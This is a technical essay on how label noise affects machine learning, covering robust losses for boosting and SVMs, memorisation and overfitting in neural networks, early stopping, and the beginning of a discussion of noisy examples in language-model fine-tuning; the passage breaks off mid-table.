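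*Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) cites experiments by Freund and Schapire (1996), and work by Maclin and Opitz (1997) and Dietterich (2000), for the observation that AdaBoost can do poorly on noisy data. The usual explanation was AdaBoost's exponential weighting. Researchers then built boosting algorithms on losses that penalize errors less steeply, partly to make the algorithms less sensitive to noise. LogitBoost uses the logistic loss, and MadaBoost uses a loss that is exponential for positive margins but linear for negative ones.

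### Support vector machines

A support vector machine also separates the classes with a line, or a plane when there are more inputs. The original, hard-margin form uses the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest examples on either side, and requires every training example to be on the side that matches its recorded label.

Suppose a classifier has one input, with negative examples at −3, −2 and −1 and positive ones at 1, 2 and 3. The boundary is at 0. Adding a correctly labelled positive example at 50 would change nothing, because only the nearest examples matter. Squared loss would shift the boundary, because it penalises a score for being too far on the right side. If a positive example at 0.8 were added but labelled negative, the boundary would move to 0.9, and the classifier would misclassify every new positive case between 0 and 0.9. If the example at 2 were wrongly labelled negative,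 there would be no solution, because no boundary puts 1 and 3 on one side and 2 on the other.

The soft-margin form permits violations and charges for them with the hinge loss:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\ 1 - y_i(w^{\top}x_i + b)\big)$$

The constant C sets the price of a violation. At the minimum, the weights have the form

$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, y_i\, x_i, \qquad 0 \le a_i \le C$$

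Examples with a margin above 1 have a coefficient aᵢ of 0. Those with a margin below 1 have a coefficient of C, and they include any mislabelled example for which the model predicts a different label from the one given. No coefficient can exceed C, however wrong the label. If C = 1 and the example wrongly labelled negative is at 2, the boundary moves from 0 to 0.5, and all six correctly labelled examples stay on the right side.

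But the formula multiplies the coefficient by the input, as happened with the Huber and absolute losses in regression. If the example wrongly labeled negative is at 50, w becomes 0 and b becomes −1 for every value of C, so the machine predicts negative for every input. The six correct examples can contribute at most 12C to w, while the bad example alone could contribute −50C.

### Four examples that defeat a convex loss

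Long and Servedio asked whether AdaBoost's trouble with noise came from the exponential loss or from convexity. They considered every convex loss that has a continuous slope and falls to zero as the margin grows, including those used by AdaBoost, LogitBoost and MadaBoost. They proved that for each such loss, and for any rate of random label flips above 0 and below 50%, there is a set of four examples that a linear separator can classify correctly, but the separator with the lowest average loss on the noisy labels gets two of them wrong.

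All four examples are positive. One is at (1, 0), two are at (g, −g) and one is at (g, 5g), where g is a small positive number that depends on the loss and the noise rate. The model predicts the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with no intercept. The weights (1, 0) classify every example correctly, since every first coordinate is positive.

With the logistic loss, g = 0.02 and no label noise, training could bring the loss close to zero by increasing w₁. At w₁ = 500 and w₂ = 0, for example, the scores would be 500 for the example at (1, 0) and 10 for the others. If each label has a 10% chance of being flipped, a tenth of the copies of (1, 0) have a negative label, and at the same weights each of those would have a margin of −500 and a loss of 500. The flipped copies therefore limit w₁ to about 2.5. At that value, the three examples close to the origin have scores of only 0.05, so the model is nearly undecided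 about them.

The other weight can still grow, because it has no effect on the score at (1, 0). Each unit of w₂ raises the score of (g, 5g) by 0.10 and lowers the score of each copy of (g, −g) by 0.02. The benefit from the increase outweighs the harm from the two decreases, so the average loss on the noisy labels is lowest at about w₁ = 2.45 and w₂ = 9.27. These weights point 75 degrees up from the horizontal axis, and any direction steeper than 45 degrees puts (g, −g) on the wrong side. The scores are 2.45 at (1, 0), 0.98 at (g, 5g) and −0.14 at (g, −g), so both copies of (g, −g) are misclassified. The average loss at these weights is 0.561, compared with at least about 0.574 for any weights that classify all four examples correctly.

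The hinge loss does not meet the theorem's conditions because its slope jumps at a margin of 1, but it fails in the same way on the same data, with weights of 1 and 9.8.

The theorem is that a bad data set exists for every noise rate, not that noise ruins every data set. With the logistic loss and 10% noise, the four examples cause errors only if g is below about 0.057. At 1% noise the limit is about 0.0085, so the example at (1, 0) must lie more than a hundred times as far along the first axis as the others. The failure requires examples of very unequal size and flipped labels on the large ones.

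Two common precautions, stopping boosting early and limiting the total size of the votes in advance, don't remove the problem. To show this for early stopping, Long and Servedio rotated the four examples so that the first round already produces the bad separator. For a limit on the votes, they constructed a different data set on which the error can be made arbitrarily close to one half.

They also tested a version with 21 yes-or-no features and both classes, in which a majority vote of the features is right for every clean example. With 10% of the labels flipped, AdaBoost's average training error over 100 data sets of 4,000 examples was 33%. LogitBoost and MadaBoost, which use gentler losses, did only a little better, at 30% and 27%.

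Cheamanunkul and colleagues ran similar tests and measured errors against the true labels of new examples. Besides AdaBoost and their implementation of LogitBoost, they tested BrownBoost and RobustBoost, whose losses aren't convex. As training goes on, the latter two reduce the weight of examples with very negative margins and in effect stop fitting them.

| Flipped labels | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | BrownBoost | RobustBoost |
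|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 23% | 22% | 0% | 1% |
| 20% | 23% | 23% | 3% | 5% |
| 30% | 24% | 24% | 9% | 12% |

In a variant of the data set with more room between the classes, AdaBoost's error at 10% noise was only 2% and LogitBoost's was 0%, so the large differences in the table depend on a data set built to produce them. BrownBoost and RobustBoost, which stop trying to fit some examples, also need a target for the share of examples to leave out. In one test with 10% noise, both had 40% error on the clean labels when the target was 8%. With a target of 12%, BrownBoost's error was 14% and RobustBoost's was 0%. For the comparison in the table, a heuristic started the target at zero and raised it whenever training stalled.

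### Trees trained with the same losses

Later papers often cited the theorem as proof that convex losses in general fail under noise. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, object that this ignores the choice of model. They wrote a single boosting algorithm that can build linear separators, decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers with the same convex losses, and ran it on Long and Servedio's examples. The linear separators fell to 50% accuracy once g was small enough. The trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers got every clean example right at every noise level tested.

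The reason is that a tree can give each leaf its own score, whereas a linear model has to set all its scores with the same few weights. If a share p of the examples in a leaf is truly positive and each label flips with probability η, the expected share of positive labels becomes

$$\tilde{p} = \eta + (1 - 2\eta)\,p$$

When η is below one half, this is above one half exactly when p is, so the leaf keeps the right prediction under any of the usual convex losses that treat the two classes alike. In the four-example data, a tree with no splits predicts a 90% chance of a positive label everywhere, which is the correct probability under 10% noise. The linear model's scores correspond to probabilities of 92%, 73% and 47%.

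Every example here is positive, so a constant prediction is enough for this success, and an intercept would fix the linear model too. Adding a negative mirror image of each example, at (−1, 0), (−g, g) and (−g, −5g), rules out this solution. By symmetry, the best intercept is then zero and the linear model fails as before, while a tree needs only one split, at x₁ = 0. Mansour and colleagues are right that convexity alone doesn't cause the failure.

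Long and Servedio wrote that linear models force a choice between many errors with small penalties and a few with large ones, and that a richer model could avoid that choice. They also cited boosting algorithms that provably tolerate random noise and that build branching programs, which are related to decision trees.

It is less clear how far the reply applies in practice, because Mansour and colleagues assume that training covers every possible input in its true proportions. In a real tree, a leaf may hold very few examples. If each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, a leaf with three examples of the same true class has about a 10% chance of having mostly wrong labels, compared with less than 0.1% for a leaf with 25. A tree that keeps splitting until each leaf holds one example reproduces every wrong label.

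Even after the reply, the theorem still applies to anyone who wants a linear model, perhaps because it is easy to interpret. Mansour and colleagues accept that such a user may have to give up convexity. In 2022 they also warned against blaming the model class alone, since the failure took a combination of loss, algorithm and model. But in the abstract of the published version, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (2023), they more bluntly identify linear separators as the source of the failure.

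### Losses that tolerate symmetric noise

Changing the loss can bring a guarantee that holds for every model class, linear ones included. Suppose there are K classes, and the recorded label is wrong with probability η, with every wrong class equally likely. Call a loss symmetric if its values over all K possible labels add up to the same constant C, whatever the model predicts:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(f(x), k\big) = C$$

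Let R(f) be the expected loss of model f on correct labels. On noisy labels, the true class y appears with probability 1 − η and each other class with probability η/(K − 1), so the expected loss is

$$R_{\eta}(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\eta)\,L(f(x), y) + \frac{\eta}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq y} L(f(x), k)\right]$$

By symmetry, the sum over the wrong classes equals C − L(f(x), y). Substituting this gives

$$R_{\eta}(f) = \left(1 - \frac{\eta K}{K-1}\right) R(f) + \frac{\eta\, C}{K-1}$$

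The last term is the same for every model, so if the factor in front of R(f) is positive, the model with the lowest expected loss on noisy labels also has the lowest expected loss on correct labels. The factor is positive if η is below (K − 1)/K, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. With ten classes and η at exactly 90%, every label is equally likely whatever the true class, so the labels contain no information about it.

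Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017) proved this result for several classes in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*. The absolute error satisfies the condition. For label k it equals 1 − p_k, where p_k is the model's probability for that class. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the sum of this error over all K labels is always K − 1. Counting errors also satisfies the condition, but cross-entropy doesn't, because −ln p_k grows without limit as p_k approaches zero.

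Ghosh and colleagues also considered noise rates that vary with the input, still with every wrong class equally likely. If the best model has zero expected loss on correct labels, the guarantee survives as long as the rate stays below (K − 1)/K for every input. Otherwise, if the best achievable loss is ρ and the highest noise rate is η_max, the loss on correct labels can rise to at most

$$\frac{\rho}{1 - \dfrac{K\,\eta_{\max}}{K-1}}$$

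With ten classes and a highest rate of 45%, that is twice ρ. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) describes a wider family called asymmetric losses, which also tolerate noise when clean labels dominate.

### What the tolerance costs

In a softmax classifier, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the recorded class's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that class. For absolute error, the size is p(1 − p). With 100 classes, p is about 0.01 at the start of training, so the gradient of the absolute error is a hundred times smaller. The extra factor of p reduces the influence of wrong labels, but also of correct labels that the model hasn't learned yet, including those of rare and difficult cases.

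*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) compares networks trained with two loss functions, cross-entropy and the absolute error, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small pictures with 10 and 100 classes. With clean labels, cross-entropy reached 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the absolute error reached 88.8%. On CIFAR-100, also with clean labels, cross-entropy reached 77.3% and the absolute error only 16.7%.

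The "unhinged" loss, 1 − m, avoids the weak start because its slope is the same everywhere. It is convex, and it is symmetric because its values for the two labels always add up to 2. The theorem about the four examples doesn't apply to it because it becomes negative for large margins instead of levelling off at zero. If the weight vector's length is limited, the best weights point in the direction of the average of y·x over the training data. Random flips multiply that average by 1 − 2η, which shortens it without changing its direction. On the four examples, the average is (1 + 3g, 3g)/4, which classifies all of them correctly.

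But *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) showed that a classifier trained with this loss can get half of the cases wrong even without noise. In its example, a quarter of the data is at (1, 0), a quarter at (g, √(1 − g²)) and half at (g, −2g), all labeled positive. The weights (1, 0) again classify everything correctly. For g = 0.05, the average of the data is about (0.288, 0.200). Using that average as the weights gives the examples at (g, −2g) a score of −0.006, so that half is wrongly classified as negative.

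The unhinged loss falls as much when the margin grows on a correctly classified example as when it grows on a misclassified one. The two distant groups therefore determine the classifier's direction, and the half of the data near the origin has little effect. The guarantee of noise tolerance still holds, but it means only that noise makes the classifier no worse, and here the classifier is no better than a coin toss even without noise. Long and Servedio add that the loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data, so the example shows a limit of the guarantee rather than typical performance.

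### Robust losses in recent experiments

Researchers have tried to keep the tolerance of wrong labels while avoiding weak learning early in training, often by mixing a symmetric loss with cross-entropy. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) lists several such mixtures. Lemire Paquin and colleagues combined two symmetric losses, the absolute error and a multi-class version of the unhinged loss, so the result, called α-MAE, is also symmetric. The gradient of the unhinged part does not vanish when p is tiny, and α sets the balance between the two losses. The table gives the average test accuracy over three runs, in per cent. The asymmetric label flips are mostly between similar classes.

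| Training labels | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, absolute error | CIFAR-10, α-MAE | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, absolute error | CIFAR-100, α-MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.5 | 88.8 | 92.6 | 77.3 | 16.7 | 74.0 |
| 40% symmetric | 69.7 | 84.3 | 88.2 | 47.8 | 7.3 | 65.9 |
| 80% symmetric | 32.6 | 47.9 | 62.1 | 14.7 | 2.4 | 29.9 |
| 40% asymmetric | 75.4 | 58.7 | 77.0 | 45.5 | 5.6 | 42.0 |

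Under symmetric noise, α-MAE is much more accurate than cross-entropy, but it is one to three points less accurate when the labels are clean. In theory, both symmetric losses tolerate up to 90% noise on CIFAR-10, yet their accuracy falls steeply at 80%. The theoretical guarantee applies to the expected loss with unlimited data, while these networks learned from a finite set that they could partly memorise.

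The advantage nearly disappears when the label flips follow a pattern. With 40% asymmetric noise, α-MAE leads cross-entropy by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 but trails it by 3.5 on CIFAR-100. The learning rate schedule mattered more here than the choice of loss. When the researchers kept the learning rate high until the last 5% of training, α-MAE's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 42.0% to 65.0%, while cross-entropy's rose from 45.5% to 49.1%.

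Human labeling errors also reduced accuracy more than random flips did. With about 40% of CIFAR-10's labels wrong, α-MAE reached 81.3% accuracy when the errors were human, compared with 88.2% under symmetric noise. It had the highest accuracy of the six robust losses tested on the human errors, about one point above the next, but the comparison did not include cross-entropy.

Other losses go further and keep the model from learning labels that look wrong. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025) tested two of these. The "piecewise-zero" loss equals cross-entropy unless p, the probability the model gives the recorded label, is below a cut-off, in which case the loss is zero. The "blurry" loss, −p^γ ln p, has a slope that changes sign at low p. With γ = 0.5, the model learns to avoid the recorded label whenever p is below about 13.5%. An untrained model gives low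 probabilities to nearly every label, so training with the piecewise-zero loss began with one pass through the data using ordinary cross-entropy.

Pellegrino and colleagues measured how well the resulting models helped find wrong labels, not how accurately they classified new pictures. Their F1 score combines the share of flagged labels that were wrong with the share of wrong labels that were flagged. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped, the score was 0.769 with cross-entropy and 0.912 with either new loss, but an older mixture of cross-entropy and absolute error scored 0.909. With 10% of the CIFAR-100 labels flipped, the piecewise-zero loss scored 0.510 and cross-entropy 0.503. Focal loss, which unlike the new losses gives extra weight to difficult examples, scored higher than both, at 0.520. The comparison favours the new losses, because the researchers reported their results at the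 best cut-off and γ for each data set and noise rate but left the older losses at their recommended settings.

Like least trimmed squares, a cut-off can also discard rare cases that are correctly labelled. If the model sees a picture of an albino animal and gives its true species a probability below the cut-off, the picture has no effect on training. The model can then learn to recognise it only if other examples raise that probability.

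## Models that fit every label, including the wrong ones

A linear classifier with two weights usually can't fit every label in a noisy data set, so it fits only some of them. A large neural network has enough parameters to fit them all. Fitting every training label exactly, including the wrong ones, is called interpolation. If 10% of the training labels are wrong, an interpolating classifier has a training accuracy of 100% but gives the wrong answer for 10% of the training examples.

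A program that stores the training set in a table and looks up each answer also reaches 100% training accuracy, but it can only guess at inputs that aren't in the table. High training accuracy is better evidence of learning when the model is rigid. A straight line that passes close to a thousand points has probably captured a real trend, because no line passes close to a thousand arbitrary points. A flexible model could have fitted the points even if there were no trend.

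### Networks trained on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how flexible ordinary neural networks are. They took CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 training pictures belong to ten classes, and replaced every training label with a class drawn at random, so the labels had no relation to the pictures. They trained four networks on the random labels with the same settings as on the true ones. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

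| Network | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The networks trained on random labels classified new pictures no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on ten classes. Yet their training accuracy was almost the same as that of networks trained on true labels. Even with true labels, networks with 100% training accuracy had test accuracies between 51% and 86%.

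Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a network reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million pictures with random labels from 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labels for n examples with d input values each. For CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 parameters, and the four networks had 1.2 to 1.7 million.

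At the time, researchers usually credited a network's success on new data to its structure, or to precautions such as weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. The experiment weakened both explanations, because the same structure could fit pure noise, and most of the networks still fitted it with weight decay switched on (AlexNet didn't). When only some of the labels were random, the networks again fitted every label, learning what signal remained and memorising the rest. Their test error rose steadily towards 90% as the random share grew.

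A network that has memorised noise can still be confident about new inputs. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks on the same random labels, each from different random starting weights. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training pictures. On new pictures, they disagreed more and grew more confident as training continued, while their accuracy stayed near chance. Disagreement stayed low when networks were trained on true labels.

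### Nearest neighbours with a fifth of the labels flipped

Most labels in a real data set are correct, and the harm from fitting the wrong ones depends on how much they affect predictions for similar cases. This is easy to calculate for the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new case the label of the most similar training example. The rule interpolates, meaning it fits every training label, because each training example is its own nearest neighbour.

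Suppose there are two classes, 20% of the training labels have been flipped at random, and the true label is the same for all cases near the new one. The nearest neighbour then has a 20% chance of carrying a wrong label, so the rule errs on 20% of new cases. If the three nearest neighbours vote, the prediction is wrong only when at least two of them have wrong labels:

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

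A majority vote of three neighbours is therefore wrong on 10.4% of new cases, and a vote of five is wrong on 5.8%. With voting, the model also no longer fits every training label, because two correct neighbours outvote a mislabelled example.

More data doesn't help a model that copies the label of the single nearest example, because that label still has a 20% chance of being wrong however close the example is. It does help if the model takes a majority vote among more neighbours as the training set grows. With 25 neighbours the error is below 0.1%, as in a tree's leaf with 25 examples, provided that all 25 are close enough to the new case to share its true label. This requires a dense training set.

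### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by how their excess risk, the error beyond that of the best possible predictor, behaves as the amount of noisy training data grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the excess risk goes to zero, and tempered if that risk settles above zero but the model still does better than guessing. It is catastrophic if the model ends up no better than guessing or, in regression, if its error grows without limit.

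To compare methods, they draw a noise profile, a curve that gives the error with unlimited data for each share η of flipped labels:

$$P(\eta) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \mathbb{E}\big[R_n(\eta)\big]$$

R_n(η) is the error of a model trained on n examples. The test labels in the classification experiments below are clean. Under the assumptions above, the profile P(η) is η for one nearest neighbour and 3η² − 2η³ for a vote of the three nearest neighbours. The profile of a benign method stays at the lowest possible error for every η below 50%. With two classes, the profile of a catastrophic method jumps to 50% as soon as there is any noise.

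Regression with one input shows why interpolating methods can fall into different classes. Suppose the training inputs are the integers from 0 to 20, and the recorded answer at 10 is too high by 1.

- Straight lines between neighbouring points confine the damage to inputs between 9 and 11. If every answer has random noise of variance σ², this method's excess squared error averages two thirds of σ², however many points there are. This is tempered.
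- A polynomial of degree 20 can also pass through all 21 points, but the error at 10 then shifts its prediction at 0.5 by about 1,219. This is catastrophic.
- A weighted average of all the answers also passes through every point if the weights grow without limit near each training input. With the right weights, the curve has a spike at 10 that gets narrower as data accumulate, and the predictions between the spikes approach the best possible ones. This is benign.

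Mallinar and colleagues also classify methods that don't interpolate.

| Kind | Methods |
|---|---|
| Benign | Networks stopped early; kernel regression with a penalty; nearest neighbours when the number of voters grows with the logarithm of n |
| Tempered | Networks trained to interpolation; kernel regression with a Laplace kernel and no penalty; nearest neighbours with a fixed number of voters |
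| Catastrophic | Kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel and no penalty; regression with as many parameters as examples |

Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of the training labels, where the weights depend on how similar the inputs are, as measured by a function called the kernel. Without a penalty, it fits every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. A kernel's eigenvalues show how readily it fits patterns, from coarse to fine. If the i-th eigenvalue shrinks as $i^{-\alpha}$, with α above 1, the squared error on noisy labels approaches ασ² as the training set grows, where σ² is the noise variance and the error of the best possible predictor. For the Laplace kernel with inputs that vary in d dimensions, α is (d + 1)/d, so the excess error is about σ²/d and noise does less harm in higher dimensions. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues shrink faster than any power of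 i, and its error grows without limit. The derivation relies on approximations from statistical physics, but simulations agreed with it.

The evidence for deep networks is experimental. Mallinar and colleagues randomly flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels in CIFAR-10, then trained a large image network to tell animals from vehicles until it fitted every label. Flipping more labels led to more errors on the clean test set. Larger training sets did not remove this harm, and the error levelled off above zero. For classification, all the plots of test error against the share of flipped labels seemed to approach lines with a slope of one, as they do for a single-nearest-neighbour classifier, where each extra percentage point of flipped labels adds a percentage point of error.

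The picture experiment had at most 40,000 training examples, so its limit is an extrapolation. A simpler test with up to 360,000 examples supports the same conclusion. The correct label was always +1, so a network only had to learn to ignore the input, but when it fitted even a few flipped labels, it failed to learn the constant.

### Stopping training early

The same networks can do much better if training ends before they fit the wrong labels. Mallinar and colleagues trained networks to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart in photographs of house numbers. When training continued until the networks fit every label, the noise profile was again roughly a rising line. When training stopped at the best point, chosen by cross-validation, the test error approached zero as the training set grew, even with a sizeable share of flipped labels.

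Early stopping works because a network learns patterns that many examples share before it learns the labels of single examples. Suppose a class has 100 pictures, 20 of them with flipped labels. All of them share one feature, and each also has a feature of its own. With the logistic loss, an untrained model gives both labels a probability of 50%, so each example pushes the weights of its features with a strength of 0.5. The 80 correct labels push the shared feature's weight one way and the 20 wrong ones push it the other way, for a net push of 30. The weight of a feature that belongs to one picture gets a push of 0.5, so the shared feature's weight changes 60 times as fast at first.

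The pulls on the common feature balance when the model gives the correct label a probability of 80%, if the individual features have hardly changed by then. The 80 correct labels pull one way with 0.2 each and the 20 wrong ones pull the other way with 0.8 each, so both sides total 16. The model then predicts the correct label for all 100 pictures. Further training can lower the loss only through the individual features, where each wrong label pulls four times as hard as a correct one.

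In a regression experiment by Mallinar and colleagues, a neural network learned the correct answer before it fit the noise. The correct answer was always 1, and the recorded answers had noise with a variance of 1, so the best possible squared error on noisy answers was 1. The training and test errors first fell together, and the test error came close to 1. Once the training error dropped below 1, it could fall further only by fitting noise, and the test error rose for the rest of training.

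*Benign Overfitting in Classification* (Wen, Teng and Zhang, 2022) reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 with 10% to 60% of the labels flipped. Validation accuracy rose and then fell sharply, and the fall was steeper with more noise. With 20% of the labels flipped, wider networks ended training with higher accuracy than narrow ones, but the best accuracy during training hardly depended on width. In some runs the accuracy fell and then partly recovered, so the first dip isn't always a reliable signal to stop training.

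Wen and colleagues saw a related effect without adding any noise. When they trained a network on ImageNet for 500 passes instead of the usual 90, its validation loss was lowest partway through. Longer training did no harm on unmodified CIFAR-10. They suspect that wrong labels in ImageNet caused the difference. Their experiments with flipped labels make this plausible, but the two data sets also differ in size and number of classes.

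Developers can often choose when to stop training even if the validation labels are noisy. If a share η of two-class labels is flipped at random, a model with a true error of e has a measured error of η + (1 − 2η)e. With 20% of labels flipped, a model with a true error of 5% has a measured error of 23%, and one with a true error of 10% has a measured error of 26%. Both measured errors are much too high, but the better model still has the lower one.

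Stopping training early may also prevent the network from learning correct but rare examples, because few other examples change its weights in the same direction. Fitting these examples can improve predictions for similar rare cases.

### Storing noise and expressing it

Interpolating models all have the same training error, so separating the harmless ones from the harmful ones requires another measure. Nikolaou (2026) proposes one in a single-author preprint, *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*. His main example has one informative feature with eight values and 16 irrelevant yes-or-no features. The informative feature determines the correct label, but random noise flips 20% of the labels for four of its values and 10% for the other four. Five methods trained on 4,096 examples all had a training error of 0.001. The error wasn't zero because a few examples had identical inputs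 but contradictory labels.

| Method | Excess risk | Expressed information, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| Random forest | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.064 | 0.406 |
| One nearest neighbour | 0.125 | 0.642 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.131 | 0.660 |

Nikolaou distinguishes storing noise from expressing it. A model stores a wrong label if someone could recover that label from the model and the training inputs. Every model that fits its training labels exactly stores all the noise in them, which is about 2,437 bits here. Storage therefore can't explain the differences in the table. A model expresses noise if the particular labels it was trained on change its predictions for new inputs.

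To measure expression at a new input, imagine training the method again and again on fresh samples. For two classes, let π be the share of these runs in which the prediction differs from the most frequent one. The expressed information V is the entropy of the predictions:

$$V = -\pi \log_2 \pi - (1-\pi)\log_2(1-\pi)$$

In the earlier example with 20% of labels flipped, π is 20% for one neighbour, 10.4% for a vote of three and 5.8% for a vote of five, so the expressed information is 0.72, 0.48 and 0.32 bits respectively.

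The excess risk at an input is |2q − 1| × π if the most frequent prediction is the best one, and |2q − 1| × (1 − π) if it isn't. Here q is the chance that the recorded label is positive, and π is the chance that a prediction differs from the most frequent one. The factor |2q − 1| appears because Nikolaou counts errors against the noisy labels. For a one-nearest-neighbour rule with 20% of labels flipped, this factor is 0.6 and π is 0.2, so the excess risk is 0.12, although the rule gets the true label wrong in 20% of cases.

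Memorise-and-smooth shows that a method can store every training label while the wrong ones have almost no effect on its predictions for new inputs. It returns the stored label for an input it has seen before, and otherwise takes a majority vote among all examples with the same value of the informative feature. Nikolaou built it for this task and specified which of the 17 features matters, so its first place shows only that this is possible. The random forest is more realistic because it had no such help. Each of its trees fits many wrong labels, but different trees fit different ones, so averaging the trees mostly cancels the errors on new inputs.

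Expression also changes during training. With gradient boosting on the same task, the excess risk was lowest after 15 rounds, at 0.011, and rose to 0.050 by round 200, while the expressed information rose from 0.09 to 0.35 bits. Excess risk varied less regularly with model size. In a regression-based classifier trained on 512 examples with 20% label noise, it was 0.034 with 64 features, 0.33 with 528 and 0.099 with 4,096. With 528 features, the model has barely enough freedom to fit every label, so small changes in the labels greatly change its predictions.

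A developer can estimate expression without any test labels by training two copies of a model on separate halves of the data and counting how often they disagree on new inputs. Nikolaou used this disagreement rate to choose among six flexible methods on 15 small data sets with added noise. On average, the chosen method's error was 0.55 percentage points above that of the best method. The gap was 1.36 points when the choice was based on held-out noisy labels and 0.56 points with five-fold cross-validation, which took about four times as much computing. When the candidates included rigid methods, whose models can be wrong in the same way every time and so express almost nothing, the gap for the disagreement rate rose to 7.5 points, compared with 2.0 for cross-validation.

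The evidence comes from networks and data sets far smaller than those in current use. Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, ran the experiments and derived some of the results, which Nikolaou says he checked.

### Errors that follow a pattern

The random-label experiment applies to systematic errors too, since a network that can fit arbitrary labels can also fit labels that are wrong in a regular way. The more reassuring results do not carry over, because the nearest-neighbour calculation, the success of early stopping and Wen and colleagues' experiments with flipped labels all depend on the labels being wrong at random.

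A vote among neighbours helps only if most of them have correct labels. If 60% of the labels in some region are wrong, using one neighbour gives the wrong answer in 60% of the cases there, a vote of three in 64.8%, and a vote of five in 68.3%. If annotators have labelled every genuine invoice as spam, a vote among neighbouring invoices will give the wrong answer however many are counted.

Early stopping fails for a similar reason. A hundred invoices with the same wrong label all change the network's weights in a similar way, so it learns the error as quickly as it would learn a correct pattern of the same size. A language model can likewise learn a false claim that recurs in its training examples faster than one that appears only once. Even a "benign" method offers little reassurance, because the term is defined by comparison with the best possible predictor of the recorded labels. If the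 labeling instructions wrongly classed invoices as spam, that predictor does too, and a benign method gets closer to it with more data.

Errors can do lasting harm even when chance picks them, if they affect one class more than the other. Suppose annotators mislabel a share ρ₀ of genuine emails as spam and a share ρ₁ of spam as genuine. A model that fits these labels well predicts spam when the true probability of spam exceeds

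$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2} - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

If equal shares of spam and genuine emails have the wrong label, and that share is below 50%, the filter's threshold for predicting spam stays at a 50% chance that the email is spam. If 30% of genuine emails are mislabeled and no spam is, the threshold falls to about 29%. The filter still classifies emails correctly when their content makes the true class clear, but it now sends those with a 29% to 50% chance of being spam to the spam folder.

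Nikolaou points out that every well-fitted method learns this same shifted threshold. Two copies trained on separate halves agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the shift, and neither does a validation set with the same kind of noise. When he made the noise depend on the class, choosing by disagreement lost 1.21 percentage points of performance, up from 0.22, and choosing by five-fold cross-validation lost 1.00, up from 0.36.

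## Wrong examples in the training of language models

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Nobody has to label this text, because the next word serves as the answer. Developers then usually add two supervised steps, fine-tuning and training a reward model, and wrong examples can enter at either step.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of prompts with example answers. For a prompt x and an answer made of the words (or pieces of words) y₁ to y_T, the loss is the cross-entropy added up over the answer:

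$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p\big(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}\big)$$

Training on an example makes each word of its answer more probable, given the prompt and the words before it. A wrong example contains an answer the model shouldn't give, such as a false claim or a faulty program. The answer's grammar, tone and format may still be correct, so the model can learn these along with the error.

For the reward model, annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model learns to give each answer a score r, with the loss

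$$\ln\big(1+e^{-(r(x,\,y_w)-r(x,\,y_l))}\big)$$

where y_w is the answer the annotator preferred and y_l is the other one. This is the logistic loss, with the difference between the scores as the margin. The language model then trains further to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A wrong example at this step is a comparison that records the worse answer as the better one.

### Corrupted answers in fine-tuning

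*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares three models on three tasks: judging whether a review is positive or negative, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and translating English into French. The researchers corrupted 20, 30 or 40% of the training examples and tested every model on the same clean examples. They gave each corrupted review the opposite label, and each corrupted question or sentence the answer or translation from another example. In separate runs, they kept the labels, answers and translations unchanged and put typing errors into about a tenth of the words in the affected inputs.

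| Task and measure | Model | Clean | 20% wrong answers | 30% wrong answers | 40% wrong answers | 40% with typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, accuracy | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 |
| | Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
| | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 |
| Questions, word overlap (F1) | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 44.0 |
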